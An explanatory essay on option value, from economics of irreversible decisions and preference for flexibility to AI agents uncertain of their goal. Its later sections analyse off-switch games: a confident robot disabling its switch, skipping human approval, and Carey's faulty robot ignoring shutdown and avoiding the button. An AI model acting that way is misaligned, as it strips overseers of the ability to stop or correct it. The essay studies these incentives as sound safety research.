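# How goal uncertainty and planning horizon determine whether an AI agent values keeping options open

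## What it means for an agent to value open options

Option value is what an agent gains by being able to choose later, when it knows more, instead of having to choose now. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why it can be better to delay an irreversible project, such as clearing a forest, even when the project looks profitable on average. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken up the idea and see both a benefit and a risk in it. People rarely specify exactly what they want from an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions), so an agent that keeps options open while its instructions are incomplete should do less irreversible damage. But shutdown closes nearly all of an agent's options, so an agent that values them may resist it. Whether an agent values open options depends largely on how sure it is of its goal and how far ahead it plans.

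### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), describes it as a loop. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, and picks an action. The action takes it to a new state, possibly partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only to the extent that the state records it.

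One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and -3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. It represents the robot's goal, so changing the rule changes the goal, even if the robot and the office stay the same. In the simplest version of the model, the rule assigns one number to each state.

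The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives two steps after the next one is multiplied by 0.81. At γ = 0 the agent is "myopic" and cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes farsighted. A myopic can-collecting robot would never go home to recharge, because the trip earns no reward and even standing still sometimes yields a can.

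An action is irreversible if, after taking it, the agent can no longer reach some outcomes, or can reach them only with great difficulty. Pushing a crate into a corner is irreversible for a robot that can push but not pull. The extreme case is entering a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Most real cases are less absolute. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest may grow back after farmers clear it, though with a different ecology.

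### The formula

Suppose an agent must pick one option from a set, and write U for the worth of an option by the agent's own goal. The agent does not know U exactly but has probabilities for it. With E standing for the average over those probabilities, the value of being able to choose after learning U is

option value = E[max U] − max E[U]

The first term is the value the agent gets by finding out what every option is worth and then taking the best, averaged over everything it might find out. The second is the value it gets if it has to choose before finding out, in which case it takes the option with the highest average value. The difference is never negative, because an agent that has learned something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

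Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derives this difference from a two-period model in which a decision maker can preserve an ecosystem now and decide again later, or alter it permanently now. Economists use "option value" for several quantities, and they call this one quasi-option value. The OECD's forest illustrates it. If the forest is ecologically precious, keeping it yields 320 in total and converting it to farmland in the second period yields 140. If it is ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and converting it yields 140. If the two cases are equally likely, a planner who learns which forest it is before deciding gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, or 230 on average. A planner who must decide before learning this does best to keep the forest, for an average of 190. Being able to decide after learning is therefore worth 40.

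This calculation does not require any single option to improve. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) applies the same comparison to agents that are unsure of their own values and can refine them by further thought. It explicitly assumes that an agent does not expect an option to turn out better or worse than its current estimate. The whole gain comes from being able to choose after learning, when the agent can take whichever option came out well.

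### Two doors

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door locks behind it and leads to room A. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, B, C and D, and no route to A. The agent will end up in exactly one room. Only the rooms give reward, and both routes take two steps. A room's value depends on the agent's goal, which the agent learns only after going through a door. Until then, the agent believes each room's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This example ignores discounting for now.

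The left door is worth 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent goes right, it learns its goal and then enters the best of three rooms. The chance that all three are worth less than x is x³, so the best is worth 3/4 on average. For n rooms, the average is n/(n + 1). If the agent had to pick a room before learning its goal, it would expect 1/2. Being able to choose afterwards is therefore worth 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as 1/4 in reward to go right instead of left. Each added room increases this value by less than the one before. The value is 1/6 with two rooms, 1/4 with three and 2/5 with nine, and it never reaches 1/2.

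Now suppose the agent knows its goal from the start, and A is worth 0.3, B 0.9, C 0.5 and D 0.2. It goes right and enters B, and it would do the same if C and D did not exist. Both terms of the formula equal 0.9, so option value is zero. If A had been the best room, the agent would have gone left and lost nothing when the door locked.

An observer who doesn't know this agent's goal should still bet that it will take the right-hand door, because each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best and three of them are in the hall. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this kind of counting to prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The uncertainty about goals in that argument is the observer's, and the agent may have no doubt about its own goal. An agent that goes right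 may simply want B, so its choice doesn't show that it values having options.

Suppose instead that the agent never learns its goal. It starts out as uncertain as before, but it must now also choose in the hall without knowing its goal, so it expects 1/2 whichever door it takes. The OECD likewise notes that delaying a public project gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version for an AI assistant whose human designer reveals the true reward function later. As the expected wait approaches infinity, the assistant can do no better than maximise its average reward across the goals it considers possible.

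An agent can also learn its goal too early for open options to matter. If it learns the goal while still in front of the doors, it walks to the best of all four rooms, for an average of 4/5, and has no further use for a choice in the hall. If it goes right and learns afterwards, it expects 3/4. Learning early would add only 1/20, because keeping three of the four rooms open already provides most of the benefit of knowing the goal before choosing a door.

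An agent that counts only the next moment is indifferent between the doors, because it will then be in either the passage or the hall, and neither gives any reward. With discount factor γ, the left door is worth γ/2 and the right door 3γ/4, so the gap between them is γ/4, which vanishes at γ = 0. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli find the same in their setting, where every way of behaving before the revelation is optimal at γ = 0. A coin on the floor of the passage would be enough to make the myopic agent choose the left door, despite the lock.

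Suppose instead that room B is worth between 0.8 and 1, and C and D are never worth more than 0.5. The agent is still uncertain about all three and still learns their exact values in the hall, but it enters B every time. It expects 0.9 with or without learning the values, so its option value is zero. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) reaches the corresponding result for AI agents whose plans no longer fit their circumstances. Such an agent can use computation to find out how badly its plan has failed, but doing so has value only if its beliefs put some weight on both sides of the point at which it would revise the plan. The agent's overall uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to the value of the information.

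### When the agent closes an option anyway

Even when the option value is positive, the agent may do better by giving up the choice. Suppose it knows for certain that room A is worth 0.8. Having a choice in the hall is still worth 1/4, but the right door is worth only 0.75 in total, so the agent should go left. If A were worth 0.6 for certain, the agent should go right, for a net gain of 0.15.

This is the difference between two measures that Traeger separates. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the agent has kept the choice open, which is 1/4 in both cases. The option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, is the agent's overall gain from being able to wait, which is 0 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. *Information and the concept of option value* likewise distinguishes the economists' option value from the value of information in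 the decision as a whole. In the original example, all these measures equal 1/4 because the two doors are worth the same without learning.

Waiting usually has a downside too. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) models a decision maker that must physically move towards one of two rewards while it gathers noisy evidence about what one of them is worth. Delay is often the best policy in this model, particularly when the two rewards are hard to tell apart at first and further observations have little downside. So we can't infer that an agent placed no value on an option just because it gave that option up. The alternative may have been better, or the downside of waiting may have been too great.

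### Four conditions

Under the formula, an open option has value for an agent only if four conditions hold. The agent must be uncertain which option best serves its goal. It must learn something about this before its final choice. What it learns must be able to change that choice. And its planning horizon must be long enough for the result to count. If any condition fails, option value is zero, however many options are open. The uncertainty in the first condition can be about the facts or about the goal.

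Irreversibility also matters, because option value affects what an agent does now only when some of its present actions close off more options than others. If the left door did not lock, and the agent could walk back and forth between the two sides, it could go through either door, learn its goal and still reach any of the four rooms. Having a choice of rooms would be just as valuable, but it would give the agent no reason to prefer one door, apart from avoiding extra walking.

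### Options as means

All this treats open options as a means to something else. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) describes this as standard practice in economics, where an extra option is valuable only if it leads to a better choice. Amartya Sen pioneered a literature on whether people also value freedom of choice for its own sake. Gustafsson (2019) argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that it has no such value. He sets out five conditions that he thinks would have to hold if it did, and gives a case in which they cannot all be true.

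A designer could make an AI agent value options for their own sake by rewarding it for the number of rooms within its reach. That agent would go right even if it knew that A was the best room by every other measure, and it would keep collecting options it had no use for, even with no uncertainty and no prospect of learning. The dispute about AI agents is mostly about whether an agent that nobody has rewarded for flexibility will still come to value it as a means to something else.

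Some researchers expect agents that are unsure of their goal to value open options. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent, uncertain about its reward function, that has to balance collecting reward now, learning the true reward, and preserving its option value in the meantime. Turner and colleagues attribute the tendency to the structure of the environment, so that even agents with fixed goals would mostly show it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified form of that view, arguing that power is a means to many different ends, but that in many situations no notion of power that fits this description will rank the agent's options. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to support the fear of existential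 risk from power-seeking AI.

These positions differ over how far ahead the agent looks and whether it already wants to serve the goal it will have later. The two-door example covers only an agent that learns a goal it wanted to serve all along, which gives it good reason to prepare for what it will learn. An agent that expected someone to replace its goal with a different one might judge the hall by its current goal and see no reason to keep rooms open for the new one.

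## Why uncertain future preferences make flexibility valuable

The economic case for flexibility starts with people who must act before they know what they will want. Koopmans (1962) raised this problem in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper he published two years later. The usual theory of long-term planning gave each person a complete ranking of future consumption from the start, so later choices merely carried out the plan. Koopmans wanted to allow for people who would rather leave some of the plan open. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, describes his paper as an attempt to formalise a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. That flexibility could be in which goods people consume at a given date, or in how they spread the same goods over time.

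### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Kreps (1979) turned the idea into a theorem in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his model, a person first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) give an example in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*: someone must decide now which menu to order from at a dinner several months away.

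To someone who already knows what they will feel like eating, a menu x is worth exactly as much as its best dish, which is the maximum of U(b) over the dishes in x, where U(b) is the value of dish b. Someone who is sure to want fish gains nothing when the restaurant adds steak. They also could not strictly prefer "fish or steak" both to fish alone and to steak alone, because the best dish on the longer menu is also on one of the shorter ones. Kreps therefore took that preference as the sign that someone is unsure of their future tastes.

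He assumed three things about how a person ranks menus:

- The ranking is complete and consistent, so the person can compare any two menus and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from its dishes.
- If adding some dishes to a menu brings no improvement, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways.

The third and least obvious axiom is that if steak adds nothing to a menu that already has fish, it still adds nothing when the menu also has pasta. If dishes matter only because the person will eat one of them, steak adds nothing to fish only when fish is at least as good in every mood the person might be in, and adding pasta doesn't change that.

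Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking fits these axioms acts as if they valued each menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

Here s is a possible future taste, U(b, s) is the value of dish b under that taste, and the maximum is taken over the dishes on menu x. The person finds the value of the best dish under each taste and adds up these values. If all tastes are equally likely, dividing the sum by the number of tastes gives the average value of choosing after learning one's taste, which is the first term of the option value formula.

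The axioms do not mention future tastes, but we can construct suitable ones from the person's ranking of menus. For any menu, we can sort all the dishes into those that would improve it and those that would not. This gives a taste with two levels, in which the dishes that would improve the menu are good and the rest are bad. Another menu satisfies this taste if it includes at least one good dish. Repeating this for every menu produces a collection of tastes. The axioms then guarantee that if one menu satisfies every taste that another does, and at least one more, the person ranks it higher.

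### What a preference for longer menus leaves open

The tastes in Kreps's formula are not unique, and Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Say there are three dishes: fish, steak and pasta. One set of tastes that fits has three members, each with a different favourite worth 2, while the other two dishes are worth 1. A menu is then worth 4 with one dish, 5 with two and 6 with three. But the following tastes fit equally well:

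| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are now worth 3, 5 and 6, so the ranking is the same, even though the first set of tastes always includes a tie for second place and the second never has one.

A preference for larger sets is evidence of goal uncertainty only if we already know that the agent values options as a means to a better final choice. A robot rewarded for the number of rooms within its reach ranks sets of rooms by size, as the diner ranks menus. Its preferences satisfy all of Kreps's axioms, so his formula represents it as unsure of its future tastes, even though it is certain of its goal.

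Dekel and colleagues narrow down the possible tastes by putting gambles on the menu. Suppose one menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and a second menu adds a coin toss between fish and steak. Under the first set of tastes, both menus are worth 5, so the extra gamble adds no value. Under the tastes in the table, the first menu is worth 4.5 and the second 5. The gain comes from taste 2, for which the new gamble is worth 1.5 on average and everything else only 1. A person's choice between the two menus therefore shows which set of tastes fits them.

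In general, they prove that at most one finite set of relevant tastes can represent the ranking when each taste judges gambles by their average worth. Their main condition is mild, requiring only that the option to toss a coin between items already on the menu makes the menu neither better nor worse. Because the ranking determines the tastes, we can compare people. If one person welcomes every added option that another welcomes, then every taste that leads the second to want flexibility does the same for the first. Welcoming more added options therefore corresponds to having a larger set of possible future tastes.

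They also drop the assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse. Someone who expects to be tempted by a sweet or a salty snack may prefer a menu with only a healthy one, and the theory represents this by giving some future tastes a negative weight. In a corrigendum to the paper, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) used examples to show that the axioms for two of its three types of representation were too weak, and supplied stronger axioms.

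Even with gambles, how likely the person thinks each taste is cannot be inferred from menu choices. A dish worth 2 under a taste with probability 1/2 adds as much to the total as a dish worth 4 under a taste with probability 1/4. Dekel and colleagues suggest fixing the scale with something the person values equally under every taste, such as money. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) instead lets choices among menus depend on observable information, to separate beliefs from tastes. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) extends the theory to many periods, where both the discount factor and the way the person's beliefs about future tastes evolve can be identified from behaviour. In this model, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to beliefs that are more spread out.

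This doesn't require the person to have a list of future tastes in mind. Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies, in which people know they have overlooked something but can't say what. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether such people really foresee the tastes in the formula, but they point to a more serious restriction, that the person must know every available action. In practice, being caught unprepared includes failing to see what one could do.

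### Preserving land or developing it

Someone who prefers larger menus still has to decide how much to give up to keep one, by comparing the gain from acting now with the value of a better choice later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this comparison for environmental policy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They quoted the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated probabilities as certainties. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

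Suppose a planner can develop a piece of wild land now, or leave it wild and decide again next period. Nobody can restore the land after development. Compared with leaving the land wild, development brings a gain of 10 this period. Next period it will bring either a gain of 60 or a loss of 50, with equal probability, depending on how much people then value wilderness. The planner will learn which it will be before the second decision.

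A planner who waits will develop only if the gain turns out to be 60, and will otherwise keep the land and get 0, so waiting is worth 30 on average. This is twice as much as developing now, which is worth 10 + 5 = 15, where 5 is the average of the uncertain gain. A planner who simply replaced the uncertain gain with its average would expect to develop next period anyway, and so would value waiting at only 5. That planner would develop now and lose the benefit of waiting.

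Using the average undervalues waiting because it includes a loss that the planner could avoid. If development yields a gain of B₁ this period and an uncertain gain of B₂ next period, developing now is worth B₁ + E[B₂]. Waiting is worth E[max(B₂, 0)], but a planner who uses averages values it at only max(E[B₂], 0). The difference between these two values of waiting is the quasi-option value, here 30 − 5 = 25. It can never be negative, so using averages can make a planner develop too soon but never too late.

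We can also subtract the 25 from the apparent benefit of developing now over waiting, which changes it from 10 to -15. A government could produce the same correction with a tax of 25 on early development. The planner doesn't need to dislike risk for this to hold, since all the figures are plain averages.

The bias disappears if the planner can undo development at no cost, because the average understates both choices by the same amount and the comparison between them is still correct. Similarly, an agent that can walk back through either door has no reason to prefer one over the other.

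Preservation can also require irreversible decisions. The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to undo. If a government has to build a specialised treatment plant to protect a lake, building now commits money that would be hard to recover, but the lake may be irreversibly damaged if the government waits. Quasi-option value is then a reason to delay the plant as well as a reason to save the lake, and both effects have to be estimated to know which matters more.

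### When later generations may have other preferences

The reasoning in the land example is the same whether the planner learns about the land or about what people want. But Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, argue that earlier work had neglected the preferences of people not yet born. Those people may care more about nature than we do, or they may be content with a more artificial world. The planner in the paper's model wants to respect those preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

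The model begins with a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. Society gets utility u(c) from consuming it at rate c, and each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. The planner discounts future utility at a rate δ. If preferences never change, the best plan is to reduce consumption steadily, at a rate equal to δ divided by a measure of how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises.

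Now suppose that preferences may change once, at an unknown date. From then on, society multiplies the utility of consumption by 1 + α with probability q, or by 1 − β with probability 1 − q. The average multiplier is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

Beltratti and colleagues prove that if Γ, the expected multiplier on preferences, equals 1, the best plan is the same as if preferences were certain never to change. The possibility that our descendants will want oil more does not justify saving more of it if an equally weighty possibility that they will want it less offsets it. When the planner knows the date of the change but not its direction, initial consumption is lower than with unchanging preferences if Γ is above 1 and higher if Γ is below 1. But a planner who knew the multiplier would be Γ would make the same choice, so the difference comes entirely from the expected change in preferences,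 not from uncertainty about it.

In a two-period version where utility is the logarithm of consumption and there is no discounting, the planner should save a share Γ/(1 + Γ) of the stock for the second period, where Γ is the multiplier's mean. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, Γ is 1 and the planner saves half, as it would if preferences never changed. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, Γ is 1.25 and the share rises to 56%.

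Beltratti and colleagues explain the result by noting that the planner is averse to risk in consumption but neutral towards risk in the preferences themselves. Another explanation is that learning the new preferences never changes a decision, so it creates no option value. After the change, the planner can only consume the remaining oil over time, and multiplying all later utility by 1.5 or 0.5 does not alter the best way to do so.

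The result changes when the stock is valuable in itself, as a forest or a landscape is. In the second model, society gets utility both from what it consumes and from what it leaves standing, and only the value of the standing stock may change. With unchanging preferences, the planner reduces the forest to a certain size and then preserves it forever. If the forest's value may rise or fall, the planner keeps a smaller forest than under certainty while waiting to find out if a rise is unlikely enough, and may keep a larger one if a rise is likely enough.

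Beltratti and colleagues could not fully analyse the case in which the possible rise and fall in how much people value the forest balance out. They noted that the value of consumption stays the same and that the planner can always cut more trees if people stop caring about the forest, and they conjectured that this hedge favours conservation.

A short calculation with their model supports them when the multiplier on the forest's value averages 1. Under certainty, the planner keeps enough forest that cutting one more small piece is worth the same as keeping it forever, and we can set that value to 1. If the value of standing forest will instead either rise or fall by half, with equal probability, the piece is worth 1.5 after a rise. After a fall, keeping it would be worth only 0.5, but the planner can cut it instead and get more than 0.5. The average is above 1, so the planner should keep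 a larger forest than under certainty. The oil planner has no such alternative after a fall, because the fall reduces the value of consumption itself.

Changing preferences favour conservation for two reasons. People may come to value the resource more on average, which would justify saving it even if the planner knew this in advance. Or the planner may be able to respond to what people turn out to want, which can make it worth saving more even if the average value stays the same.

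### When learning more favours less flexibility

An agent that expects to learn more does not always have reason to keep more options open. Larry Epstein found in a 1980 paper, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, that the prospect of learning never makes an agent worse off but can lead it to choose a less flexible first step.

Suppose an agent chooses how much of something to keep for later, x, then receives some information and makes its final choice. Let p be the probability it assigns to one of two possibilities after receiving the information, and J(x, p) the value of the best final choice. Better information spreads p out, so the agent is more often nearly certain one way or the other, but the average of p stays the same.

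Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which is the benefit of keeping slightly more. If this slope is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards), spreading p out raises the average slope, and the agent should keep more. If the slope is concave (its graph curves downwards), the agent should keep less. If it is neither, whether the agent should keep more or less depends on the details. J itself is always convex in p, which is why information never makes the agent worse off, but this does not determine whether the slope is convex or concave.

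The land example meets the condition for keeping more. Developed land leaves no choice, so its value is linear in p. The value of preserved land is convex because the planner can respond to what it learns. The benefit of preservation is the difference between the two, which is also convex, so better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. But this relies on the choice being all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some standard conclusions need modification when a planner can choose any level of development in between.

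The effect can fail in a simple budgeting problem. A planner spends part of a budget now and saves the rest for two projects. Only one of the projects will turn out to be wanted, and each is equally likely to be the one. A planner who learns which it is before dividing the savings puts everything into that project. Otherwise the planner splits the savings evenly and wastes half. Saving more is the flexible choice, because it leaves every later spending plan affordable that a smaller sum would, and others besides. The best share to save depends on how the planner values an amount c spent now or on the wanted project:

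| Value of spending c | Share saved without learning | Share saved with learning |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 33% | 50% |
| ln c | 50% | 50% |
| −1/c | 59% | 50% |

Learning which project is wanted has two opposing effects on saving. The planner has a reason to save more because each unit saved does more good, but also a reason to save less because providing for the wanted project takes fewer units. With √c the first effect is stronger, and with the logarithm the two cancel out. With −1/c the second is stronger because very small amounts are disastrous. A planner who will never learn which project is wanted has to save heavily to give both enough, while one who expects to learn can spend more of the budget immediately.

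## AI agents designed to be unsure of their goal

AI researchers can deliberately design an agent to be unsure what people want. Because any single reward function is likely to be wrong somewhere, they give the agent a probability distribution over many reward functions and the goal of maximizing whichever one is correct. An agent that accounts for this uncertainty and expects to learn more should avoid closing off outcomes that people may turn out to want.

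### Acting before the goal is clear

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Rohin Shah and Herke van Hoof develop this view in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*. Their agent can't finish learning before it acts, so it has to balance immediate reward, learning and option value. They point out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how we like our walls painted before baking a cake.

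In principle, an agent would strike this balance by itself if it correctly calculated its expected reward, including the effects of everything it might learn. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that existing methods for this calculation needed a lot of computation and worked only where option value did not matter. They therefore used a penalty adapted from attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method by Turner and colleagues that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals.

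Write Q_r(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues reward function r as well as it can. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The impact of an action is

Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

This is how much the action reduces the agent's ability to pursue a goal, averaged over the goals it considers possible. Increases in ability count as zero. AUP subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the agent plans with

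R(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead leave the reward alone and subtract the penalty only when the agent selects its next action:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a)]

Suppose a robot can turn flour into dough, and then turn the dough into either a cake or avocado toast. Its owner is equally likely to want either one. The right dish is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Making dough has no impact, because both dishes need it. Baking the cake has an impact of 0.45, because there is a 50% chance that the owner wants toast, in which case baking the cake reduces the value the robot can achieve from 0.9 to 0.

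With λ = 2, baking the cake earns 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 after the penalty. A robot with the penalty in its reward foresees this, so it neither makes the dough nor bakes the cake. A robot that applies the penalty only when selecting actions makes the dough, because its Q-value still includes the reward from the dish that could follow. It then stops, because waiting scores 0.45 and baking scores −0.4. With λ = 1, the first robot makes the dough and bakes the cake, for a penalised reward of 0.05, while the second still stops at the dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted an agent to behave like the second robot, starting on a plan and pausing just before the step that would destroy option value.

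Pausing makes sense if the owner will soon say which dish they want, but the rule does not account for whether they will. Waiting scores well only because the Q-value is calculated as if the robot will bake at the next step, and it is calculated the same way at every later step. If the owner never says anything, the robot waits forever. An agent that valued options only as a means to a better choice would bake one of the dishes immediately.

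### Static and resolving uncertainty

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an entry in a research competition called the Agency Challenge, distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks over time from static uncertainty. Under static uncertainty, an agent should maximise a weighted average of the possible goals, like the assistant whose designer never reveals the true reward function. Suppose goal i has probability pᵢ, and a plan has value Vᵢ under that goal. The plan's expected value is Σ pᵢVᵢ. Because rewards add up, this equals the plan's value to an agent certain of a single goal, the average reward function Σ pᵢRᵢ. The two agents therefore rank all plans the same way.

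An example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows what this means in practice. An assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. If she cares most about speed, each hour costs her 9 points and each dollar 1 point. If she cares most about price, it is the other way round. Assuming that both are equally likely, the flights score as follows:

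| Flight | Alice wants speed | Alice wants a low price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that will never find out what Alice wants should book the $2 flight, which is not the best flight under either goal. It behaves just like one that is certain she dislikes hours and dollars equally. But if Alice can answer a question before the seats sell out, the assistant should ask and then book the flight she prefers, for a score of −18. Keeping all four flights available until she answers is worth 17 points.

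Goal uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small test in which an agent infers rewards from an expert's behaviour and can reach its goal faster by crossing a square whose reward it does not know. When the agent maximises its average estimate of the reward, it crosses the square because it expects 8.0 from crossing and 5.2 from going around.

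The Agency Challenge entry also uses goal uncertainty to work out which options are worth keeping. Counting the states an agent can reach gives credit for useless options, such as a million new ways to suffer, and for states that nobody could deliberately bring about. A Rubik's cube can reach any arrangement, but this doesn't help someone who can't solve it. The entry proposes measuring how well one could achieve each possible goal by aiming at it, then averaging the results, weighted by each goal's probability. This is the first term of the option value formula, with goals in place of states of knowledge. The entry leaves open who chooses the final goal, and warns that an AI system might influence the choice.

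### The off switch

The best-known application of this idea concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether an action would be good for them. The action is worth U to the human, and shutting down is worth 0. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

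*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 60%, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she turns it down, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, so the option of not acting, which the off switch keeps open, is worth 8 to Rob.

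The size of this incentive depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. If the human is rational, they allow the action whenever U is positive and stop it whenever U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while acting immediately is worth μ. The two differ only when U is negative, when the human prevents a loss of −U. Averaging that loss over the normal distribution gives the incentive to defer:

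Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that the action is harmful. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, Δ is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.40.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If this human allows the action with probability P(U), the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²E[P′(U)] − μ Pr(switched off)

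The first term is larger when the human's approval depends more strongly on how good the action is. The second is what the robot would lose if it were equally likely to be shut down by something unrelated to U, such as lightning. The table gives the incentive for μ = 1, with a rational human and with one who would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 27% of the time:

| Standard deviation σ | Rational human | Human who makes mistakes |
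|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.26 |

If the human is rational, the robot's incentive to leave its off switch working is never negative, but it is close to zero once the robot is fairly confident about its goal. If the human makes mistakes, a confident robot does better by disabling the switch. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

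Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Even with a rational human, asking may not be Rob's best option, because, as Neth points out, the robot might mishear the answer. Suppose Rob hears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability ε, and acts on what it hears. In the example above, asking is still better than booking immediately if ε is below about 31%. But if Rob believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking immediately is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth also argues that an agent may rationally refuse free information if it gives extra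 weight to bad outcomes, or if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

The robot may also know something that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, describes an assistant that writes code to delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the two can get an average payoff of at most 1. They get 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system, which could crash an old computer. Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer even less often.

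### When the agent becomes confident

The main objection to relying on goal uncertainty is that an agent's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. This is harmless if the agent has learned what people want, but people most need an off switch when the agent has learned the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns −50 into 54.

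A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1 and the 0 it would get by shutting down, so it ignores whatever the human tells it. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which reduces the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. The faulty robot is still quite unsure of its goal, but every value it considers possible leads to the same choice, as with the agent that enters room B whatever the exact values of the rooms turn out to be.

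Carey shows that the human can get an average of 0.9 if engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of the system working correctly, rather than on the whole reward model being free of errors.

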